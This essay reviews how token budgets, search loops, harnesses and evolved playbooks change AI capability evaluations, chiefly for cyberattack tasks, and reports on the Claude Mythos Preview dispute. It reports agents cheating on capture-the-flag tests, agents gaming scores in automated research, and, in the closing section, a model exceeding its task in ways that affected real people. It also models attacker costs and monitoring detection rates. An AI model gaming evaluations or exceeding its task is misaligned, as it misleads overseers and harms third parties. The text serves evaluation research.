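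HealthBench is the clearest case where a longer run didn't help. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. A different harness might still raise their scores, but there is no sign that a higher token limit would raise them much.

### Security tasks

The cybersecurity results matter more for dangerous-capability evaluations. In a capture-the-flag task, an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI tested ten models on 71 of these tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and all ten were still improving at the limit.

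Only two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens, out of 355 runs (five at each of 71 tasks), would put a model above the threshold. The result shows that the curves hadn't flattened, but not that every model had much more to gain.

Other results suggest that the gains are substantial. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an outsider could easily afford one.

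The budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the best models' horizon on security tasks was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A team that always tests at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate both the current models and the pace of progress.

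This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's earlier study of The Last Ones and a simulated attack on an industrial control system, found that the performance of seven models did not plateau as the token budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues later added results on The Last Ones, in which three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made little progress at any budget, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview,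 which had already completed most of the 32 steps.

Evaluators don't always follow this evidence. In a later comparison of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, AISI still gave each model five attempts per security task at 2.5 million tokens each. The best open model matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, at 100 million tokens, The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a gap of about seven months between open and closed models. The tasks were different, so the budget may not explain the wider gap, but the gap should widen at large budgets if newer and stronger models make better use of extra tokens.

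### What newer models do with a larger budget

An average score can rise for several reasons. McFadyen and colleagues therefore looked separately at three parts of the improvement between model generations:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs.
- **Efficiency** is how few output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs in which it solves a task within its reach.

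Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, including the capture-the-flag tasks, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The largest gains in reach were on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks, mainly on the harder ones.

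Requiring two successes in five runs avoids crediting a model for a single lucky run. That makes sense for comparing model generations, but it is too strict for judging what an attacker could do. A model that solves a task in 10% of runs has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five. Under the study's rule, the task would usually count as out of reach, though an attacker would need ten runs on average to solve it once.

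### One long run or ten short ones

The same budget can pay for one long run or for several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on the five main benchmarks, by calculating pass@k when $k$ runs share a fixed total. At each benchmark's limit, ten shorter runs did better on average than one long one, but the size of the advantage varied:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
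|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The first two benchmarks require only a written answer, so starting over wastes little work. In the other three, the model works with files and tools, and a run that ends too early may do most of the work without completing the task. Splitting the budget across several runs helps only if each run is long enough to finish.

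The HealthBench result also comes partly from how the researchers scored it. HealthBench gives partial credit, so for this comparison they counted any score above the median as a success. Ten runs give a model ten chances to score above the median, whether or not anyone could tell which answer was best.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the six models, including the newest from each company, did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that once an agent in a long run has summarized its history a few times, it improves no faster than independent sampling would. On a shape-packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions did better than one or ten.

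The two results are consistent if the useful length of a run depends on the task and the model. A much shorter run leaves work unfinished, and a much longer one uses tokens that would be better used on a fresh start. Neither study shows what that length is for security tasks. McFadyen and colleagues left the cybersecurity benchmarks out of this comparison, so we don't know whether an attacker with 50 million tokens would do better to use them all in one run or split them across five.

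### Models that succeed every time

Models have improved a great deal since that study. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no route that the designers had deliberately left open. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

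With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is very likely above 78%, so an attacker would have little need to repeat attempts. The length of each run still matters. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run at $168, the success rate would have been about 50%. GPT-6 Astra would have done worse, since its median cost was $429.

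For these results, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test shows that the models can get through a well-secured network when nobody responds to them, but not how they would do against an active security team.

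### Knowing whether an attempt worked

A larger budget is most useful to someone who can tell when an attempt has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when it didn't. Without feedback, nearly all runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Feedback helped less on SWE-Bench Pro and had no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

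This kind of feedback is unrealistic for much of the work people do. A doctor or scientist with a difficult question usually has nobody to say "wrong, try again" until the answer is right, so scores from runs with feedback can overstate how useful a model would be to them.

Security is different because an attacker can often check the result. Attackers can try to take control of a program on their own computer thousands of times without anyone noticing, and see whether each attempt works. So it was reasonable for AISI to tell models when they had completed a security task. McFadyen and colleagues make the same point about any task with an outside check, such as running code.

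The argument is weaker when the target is a remote system. An attacker can install the same software at home but may not be able to copy the target's settings, passwords or network. Some steps then have to happen on the real system, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise gets the attacker noticed and locked out with probability $d$. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. With an unlimited budget, the chance of eventually succeeding is

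$$\frac{p}{p+d}$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $d = 0.01$, this is about 9%. With no risk of detection, at least one of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at the same success rate. When detection ends the attack, a larger budget soon stops helping, and the attacker needs a better model or a method that is harder to detect.

$d$ depends on the defenders and may be quite low. When AISI ran agents against a staging copy of its own systems, with the same defenses as the real ones, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, but a more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it. A safety case that relies on defenders noticing attackers therefore needs evidence about the monitoring that real targets use.

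False alarms also raise the cost of a search. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 1,000 runs at $1 each produce five correct reports of security flaws and 100 wrong ones. If a program can check the reports for free, each real flaw costs $200. If a person has to check them at $100 per report, each real flaw costs $2,300, of which $2,100 is for checking. In the second case, reducing false alarms would save much more than using a cheaper model.

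### Flaws in real software

Practice networks may differ from the software that people use. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real open-source software with known, serious flaws. It kept the model and the harness fixed and changed only a set of written instructions, which the paper calls a playbook.

The EvoHunt system starts with an empty playbook. An agent looks for flaws in a piece of software, an evaluator compares its findings with the published flaw, and another agent revises the playbook to correct mistakes. The system keeps a revision only if it improves the results. EvoHunt learned from 813 flaws published between 2023 and 2025, and the researchers then tested the final playbook on 371 flaws published in the first four months of 2026.

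With an empty playbook, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness produced a working exploit for four of the 371 flaws, or 1.1%. With the evolved playbook, it did so for 23, or 6.2%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores may leave out some real findings, because an agent got no credit for discovering a different flaw in the same software.

Unlike the searches in AISI's study, EvoHunt does most of its work before the test begins. It saves what it has learned as a text playbook, and later runs start with that playbook. An evaluator who gives a model a very large token budget but no playbook could therefore still underestimate what outsiders can do, since they can build one the same way from published flaws.

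The playbook can also help other models. Wang and colleagues evolved one with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, and it raised the score of the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B from 2.4% to 6.5%. The search takes a lot of compute but needs to happen only once, after which anyone with a copy of the playbook can use it.

All of these tests ran on local copies of software. Wang and colleagues excluded flaws that depend on live services, cloud systems or conditions found only in real use, so the agent could check every exploit itself. The 6.2% doesn't measure how often the same agent would succeed against a remote target. But the method also found new problems, with 28 confirmed reports to 18 open-source projects.

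A stronger model can also reduce the cost of finding exploits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. It also reports that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's, although the two models have the same price per token. Irregular is reporting the flaws privately to the organizations responsible.

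Token prices differ so much between models that the same number of tokens can represent very different budgets in dollars. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run. Whether those runs are worth buying depends on whether the cheaper model has any reasonable chance of success.

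### Searching for research ideas

Developers also test whether models can do AI research, because a model that does it well could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. A model may score very differently when it can try its ideas and improve them than when it submits only one idea.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built such a search at Anthropic to train small models out of bad habits, such as deceiving people or agreeing with whatever a user says. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one habit at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

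For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten habits. They had up to eight hours for each idea but couldn't test and revise it. On all seven, the search found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long would cost about $130, at about $4 per agent per hour and excluding GPUs, while a person who used the full eight hours cost $1,200.

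The comparison doesn't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of being able to keep trying, because only the AI agents could do so. The search also tested about 150 methods for each habit, while people proposed about four. Measuring how much of the advantage came from the search would require testing the agents' first ideas, or testing people who could also revise theirs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that this isn't a direct comparison.

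Giving the agents a human idea to start from made little difference to the final results across 30 runs with human ideas and 30 without. The starting point therefore seems to matter less once a search can test and improve its methods.

The winning scores are somewhat too high, since each is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. But the top method also beat the untrained model for all ten habits on a benchmark that the agents never saw, so the improvement is unlikely to have come only from noise or from tricks that suited the visible tests.

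Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected and excluded cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 trajectories. In some, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it built training data to imitate the test or hid a step that broke the rules.

### Scores that are too high

A small budget can hide some of a model's capability, but a score can also be too high if the model cheats. Kouremetis, at the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark. The agents had web access and could find published solutions. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every run for cheating, and a person settled the unclear cases.

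When agents had no instructions about cheating, they cheated in 78 of their 210 passes (37.1%), either by looking for published solutions or by searching the test machine for the answer. The average model passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved 26.1% without signs of cheating. Two of GPT-5.4's ten passes showed no signs of cheating.

The lower figure isn't a perfect measure of ability either, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 had eight clean passes in these runs, but 20 when Kouremetis told it to solve the tasks legitimately. The average for all the models with valid runs rose to 36%, above the 26.1% left after removing the passes that involved cheating. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator therefore has to repeat the test with the shortcuts closed off or at least forbidden.

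Even 36% may be too low, since each run had to end after 30 minutes or 1,000 steps and used about 3.7 million tokens on average. AISI used different tasks but found large gains well beyond that budget. Raising Dreadnode's limits alone would be risky because the agents would also have more time to look for the answers.

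## Does the capability belong to the model or to the search?

Larger token budgets, written playbooks and the chance to test ideas all raised scores in those studies while the models stayed the same. Whether the extra points measure the model's ability depends partly on the definition of ability.

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose a conditional analysis, on which, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". "Reliably" excludes lucky successes. The conditional allows for abilities that a model doesn't normally use, so a model that refuses to write software exploits may still be able to write them. "Tried" is in quotation marks because a model can attempt a task without wanting anything.

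This rough version leaves open how much activity counts as one try. A person threading a needle may miss five times, and we still say they can thread a needle. They can see whether the thread has gone through and keep trying until it has. A model that writes a working exploit once in 1,000 attempts may need other software to check each attempt and run the next one. People who disagree about whether the model can write exploits often agree on its success rates for one attempt and for thousands, but disagree about which rate describes "the model".

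### The case for crediting the search

The argument for crediting the search goes like this:

- A single attempt by the model almost always fails.
- The pipeline around the model usually succeeds.
- The pipeline checks attempts, selects among them and remembers the good ones, and the model does none of these things.
- So the capability belongs to the pipeline and not to the model.

FunSearch fits the premises fairly well, except that few of its runs succeeded. Its database held all the memory, and someone who asked the model alone for a record-breaking set of points would almost certainly have got nothing useful.

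The conclusion still doesn't follow. The premises show that the model isn't enough by itself, but the search isn't enough by itself either. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the same search solved some problems with Gemma-2B and none with the Pythia models.

In a larger comparison, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran one vulnerability scanner, DeepSec, on a real product's code with 24 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it. The scanner picks out suspicious files, an agent investigates them, and the same model then rechecks its findings. With the same agent software, GLM-5.3 averaged 121 confirmed security flaws per run and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 11.5. If the capability belonged to the scanner alone, the two averages should have been similar.

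The premise about single attempts is also less clear than it looks, because one attempt can include a search. A reasoning model can try an approach in its chain of thought, notice a mistake and start again before it submits an answer. An agent can run the tests and repair its code. If a developer takes a loop of twenty calls and trains a model to do the same work in one long attempt, the amount of searching may hardly change. But according to the argument, the capability would now belong to the model, because single attempts succeed.

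### When training does the searching

Training can also give a model the selection and memory it lacked. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. This is also a search, but it stores its results in the model's weights instead of a database. The trained model may then succeed in one attempt at something that used to take hundreds.

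Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and eventually solved more of the problems. They concluded that training had mostly made the base model's rare successes common, while making some other solutions harder to find.

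One reply is that pass@k counts the base model's lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 63% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if another model judged the reasoning correct too, and the trained model kept its lead. Guessing can't explain the whole result, though, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to guess a program that passes a full set of tests.

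Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more kinds of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. This is evidence of a new ability, though a model that solves a problem about 1% of the time could still fail, for example, 256 attempts in a row.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A base model could in principle produce almost any answer, so one can always describe training as making a rare success common. If training raises a success rate from one in a trillion to one in ten, no practical best-of-N search with the base model would have found the answer, and it seems fair to call the ability new. If training raises the rate from one in 200 to one in two, anyone with the base model and a way to check answers could already do the task. For a safety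 test, the base model's success rate therefore matters more than whether the ability counts as new.

### If anyone can write the loop

The strongest practical reason to attribute the capability to the model is that the search may be easy to supply. OpenEvolve is free, and best-of-N takes a few lines of code. If a model needs only a simple loop and an evaluator to write software exploits, releasing the model gives that ability to everyone who can build the loop and pay for the attempts. The fact that a developer released the model without the loop would be a poor reason to call it safe.

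Someone defending the developer could reply that an ability that needs a costly search poses a different risk from one that is available on request. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and one in 1,000 produces a working exploit. An exploit then costs $10,000 on average, compared with $20 from a model that succeeds half the time. A criminal group with one valuable target might pay either price. A group that needs a different exploit for each of 500 targets would pay $5 million with the first model and $10,000 with the second.

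A long search can also expose the attacker. If the model runs on its developer's servers, and monitoring has an independent 0.5% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of making 1,000 attempts unnoticed is below 1%. This protection disappears when the attacker can download the model.

I think the reply is right about the size of the risk, but it doesn't show that the capability belongs to the loop rather than the model. It shows that an answer to "can the model do this?" should include the resources required. The reply also fails when the loop needs few resources and runs privately, as it would for an attacker testing exploits on a home computer.

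### Dividing the credit

One might hope to settle the matter by measuring how much each part contributes. Suppose a weak and a strong model have these success rates on the same task:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0% | 10% |
| Strong model | 5% | 60% |

If we start with the weak model, replace it with the strong model and then add the search, the strong model adds 5 points and the search adds 55. If we add the search first, the search adds 10 points and the strong model adds 50. Both calculations use the same four success rates.

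The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, averages over the possible orders:

$$\text{model: } \frac{(5-0)+(60-10)}{2}=27.5 \qquad \text{search: } \frac{(10-0)+(60-5)}{2}=32.5$$

These shares add up to 60, but they don't measure what each part contributed separately. The better model by itself adds 5 points, the search by itself adds 10, and the other 45 appear only when both are present. The Shapley value splits those 45 points equally because it treats the two parts symmetrically, and nothing in the data supports an equal split over giving one part a third and the other two thirds.

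The shares also depend on how we divide the system into parts. Suppose the search consists of a sampling loop and an evaluator, and neither helps without the other. If we count them separately, the Shapley value is 20 points each for the model, the loop and the evaluator. The model's share drops from 27.5 to 20, although the system and its results haven't changed.

In the invented example, the parts reinforce each other. They can also substitute for each other, as happened when Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a short prompt with a detailed one that lists kinds of flaws and explains how to avoid false alarms. These are the average numbers of confirmed security flaws per run:

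| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 |

With the short prompt, the stronger model finds 49.5 more flaws than the weaker one, GLM, but with the detailed prompt it finds only 15 more. The detailed prompt more than doubles GLM's total and barely helps the stronger model. Part of GLM's gain may come from doing more work, since its cost per run rose from about $13 to $71. The share of its reports that didn't hold up also rose, from 13% to 28%.

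Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasize another comparison, between the short prompt and a detailed prompt that also includes a map of how the program's functions call one another. Weighted by severity, findings rose by 86% for the small Gemma model, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5. These gains can't simply be credited to the map, because compared with the detailed prompt alone, it raised the number of security findings only for Gemma and lowered it for the other three. Each figure comes from only two runs, and a model's total could change by a third between runs.

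### Comparisons that hold one part fixed

In AlphaEvolve's mathematical runs, how well extra search made up for using a cheaper model varied with the problem. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap language model with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a fairly simple inequality, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model still cost much less overall, and many runs with it beat the best published bound for a few dollars in model fees. On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

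A better model didn't always help, either. Some runs with only expensive models did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's ideas were worse on average but more varied. A model's contribution to such a search depends on which other models it is used with.

FunSearch used millions of samples and AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, but this difference is harder to interpret because AlphaEvolve has both stronger models and a different search, which also allows much longer evaluations. According to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, while AlphaEvolve benefits from better ones. A better model may therefore help little until the search can make use of it.

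Results also depend on the people who set up the problem. *Simple Baselines Are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate evolutionary pipelines with two much simpler methods on mathematical bounds, agent design and machine-learning competitions, and the simple methods did as well or better in all three areas. On the mathematical problems, performance depended mainly on how experts had defined the space of possible solutions and what knowledge they had put into the prompt. This is in some tension with Novikov and colleagues' finding that removing evolution from AlphaEvolve clearly hurt performance, though they tested only two problems. If the simple methods do work as well, an outsider may still need an expert to set up the problem, but doesn't need a sophisticated search loop.

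Studies of harnesses usually find that the harness affects scores, but the size of the effect varies widely. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one coding harness raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, a gain of 24.2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own score ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, a difference of 20 points. Srikanth and colleagues held the model fixed in AIDE², and their loop raised its agents' average score from 0.703 to 0.778 by rewriting the harness.

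One careful way to separate the effects is to run every model in every harness several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this with five models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks. They write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on repetition $\sigma$ as

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how much better or worse than average the model does across all harnesses, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness across all models. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the effect specific to that pairing of model and harness, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is variation between repetitions. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no harness was best for every model and task.

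This method at least reports the interaction separately. It assigns 32.6% of the variation in the invented table above to the model, 45.6% to the search and 21.8% to the interaction. But these percentages depend on which models and harnesses the study includes. Adding a very weak model, for example, will usually raise the model's share even though no harness has become less useful.

This may help to explain why *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports such small effects. It tested three open models, each in three harnesses, on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. If the three models were about equally good, the model's share would be small even if models matter a lot in general. These shares also aren't comparable with those from *MedicalHarness*, which averaged over tasks before dividing up the variation. The harness still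 affected token use, since Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

A small average effect can also hide large effects that cancel out. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation on four safety benchmarks. On the one that measured sycophancy (agreeing with a user regardless of the facts), a harness that splits each question into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. That harness often removed the multiple-choice options before passing on the question, so it may have changed what the test measured as well as how the models behaved.

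It is also unclear whether stronger models depend less on their harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that they would, but found no such pattern on a set of general research tasks. The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, or 14 points if attempts affected by a software defect are included. One of the three harnesses also had different web tools. Even so, the result is a reason not to generalize from the vulnerability scanner, where the strongest model gained least.

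### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

All these difficulties came up in a public argument in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. If the ability came mostly from the search around the model, withholding the model would achieve much less.

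*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple harness. The model first rates each of a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. Separate agents then focus on different files, starting with the most promising. Each agent reads the code, runs the program and either reports a flaw with a demonstration or concludes that there is none. A final agent filters out reports that are wrong or unimportant.

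In about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the agents found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but that figure leaves out the rest of the search, which was necessary because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

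Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another test, with one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, Opus 4.6 never got full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten targets. The search does not easily explain these results, because the experiment stayed largely the same while the model changed.

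Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that the system around the model is what competitors can't easily copy. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells such a system and gains if customers agree with him. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells models.

AISLE gave small, cheap models the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. All eight recognized the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that lets an attacker take over a machine, and one worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw. Fort acknowledges that these tasks were easier than Anthropic's. The models received only the relevant function, with some explanation, and the OpenBSD prompt told them to consider what happens when a sequence number wraps around, which is central to that flaw.

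A reader then pointed out that one model also reported the FreeBSD flaw in code that had already been patched. AISLE tested this, and three of the models made the same mistake in all three runs. Of the models that completed three runs, only one was right every time. This considerably weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, since a program that always answers "vulnerable" would have got the same score.

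Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the choice of code mattered. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave five models the whole file instead of the function, eight times each. Only one of the 40 runs named the right OpenBSD function as its main finding and identified most of the flaw. For FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 named the right function and part of the problem in two of its eight runs, and no other model had it as the main finding. Given just the function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did far better on both flaws, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the OpenBSD one every time.

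Picking out the right function is therefore a large part of the work, but it may not need a strong model. A program can run a cheap model on every function in turn. And if GPT-5.4 does find the FreeBSD flaw in a quarter of its attempts at the whole file, at least one of ten attempts would find it about 94% of the time. Someone would still have to recognize the right report among the wrong ones.

*System Over Model*, Fort's follow-up, describes a test of almost exactly this. AISLE wrote a simple scanner that shows every file to a cheap model and puts the model's findings through several rounds of checking. With GPT-5.4-nano, the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw in two of three tests on the relevant file. AISLE then scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD files and found new bugs, some of which the maintainers have confirmed. Together, the experiments cost under $100 in model fees. But hundreds of findings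 passed the automatic checks, and AISLE reviewed only the top 30 to 40. Fort also doesn't report finding the subtler OpenBSD flaw this way.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a blogger who teaches a course on such methods, reports trying the scanner with two open models on about 50 files. The first run with each model missed the known FreeBSD flaw, but Gemma 4 31B then found it in all 17 repeat scans of the file that contains it. False alarms were a bigger problem. Only one of Gemma's original 30 findings was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the 30 findings to five, and in separate tests it kept the known flaw every time. Better search therefore made up for part of the model's weakness in this test, but the output was still too unreliable to use unchecked.

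Mythos Preview's findings seem to include a much smaller share of false positives. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the model's 23,019 candidate flaws and judged 90.8% of those to be real. The rate for the rest could be lower, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for human review first.

Fort points out in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE also found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its scan. That shows Anthropic's search was incomplete, but not that AISLE's is better. Two searches of a large codebase will usually find different flaws, and the second can only report what the first missed. Galea Curmi and Wilde's 24 combinations also found different flaws. Even the best one found only 60% of all the security flaws that the group found in two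 runs each.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from turning it into an exploit. On a combined index of security benchmarks that mostly test exploit-writing, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months. It was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after the model's release, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so a larger search could explain part of the rise.

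I think AISLE is right that cheap models with wide coverage can find many of the simpler flaws. But the Firefox results show a large difference between models in writing exploits, which AISLE tested only by asking models to describe what they would do. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, so evidence about finding flaws doesn't address Anthropic's main reason for restricting access.

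### Cause, prediction and responsibility

People who ask whether to credit a result to the model or the search may be asking what caused it, what predicts the next one, or who is responsible for it, and these questions can have different answers.

We can test whether a part caused a result by changing that part and seeing whether the result changes. For the Firefox exploits, Anthropic changed the model and the result changed enormously. For the OpenBSD flaw, Carlini and colleagues don't report 1,000 runs of the same harness with an older model, so we don't know how much Mythos Preview mattered to that discovery. Even if an older model had missed the flaw, that wouldn't show that the model was the only cause, since removing the harness might also have prevented the discovery.

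To predict how well the next user will do, an evaluator needs to know which model and search that user will have and how the combination performs, but doesn't need to divide the credit between them. If an evaluator measured only three of the success rates in the invented table (0%, 5% and 10%) and assumed that the gains add up, they would predict 15% for the strong model with search, when the true figure is 60%. The same method applied to GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 would predict 121 flaws, but the scanner found 86.5. Because the method can predict too little or too much, no correction is safe, and evaluators have to test the combination.

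Responsibility isn't proportional to causal contribution either. If two people steal a safe that neither could lift alone, we hold each of them responsible for the whole theft. A person who runs thousands of attempts against a hospital's network has chosen to attack it, however much of the work the model did. The model's developer may also be responsible if it could have foreseen that people would build such a loop and could reasonably have prevented the harm. When a search exploits its own evaluator, as GenProg did without a language model, the people who wrote the scoring rule and relied on the result are responsible.

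## Testing for evasion of oversight when attempts can be repeated

The people responsible for a search need to know how likely the search is to get past the controls meant to contain it. Tests usually report a per-attempt rate, the share of runs in which the model did something it wasn't allowed to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives one such rate, from a capture-the-flag task that the UK institute set Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations.

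That is 21% of runs, but the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. If the rate is 21% and runs are independent, ten more runs would include at least one such action about 90% of the time, so the per-attempt figure understates the risk when the test is repeated. The risk in ordinary use would be much lower than 21%, because people rarely ask the model to hack anything and its safeguards are on.

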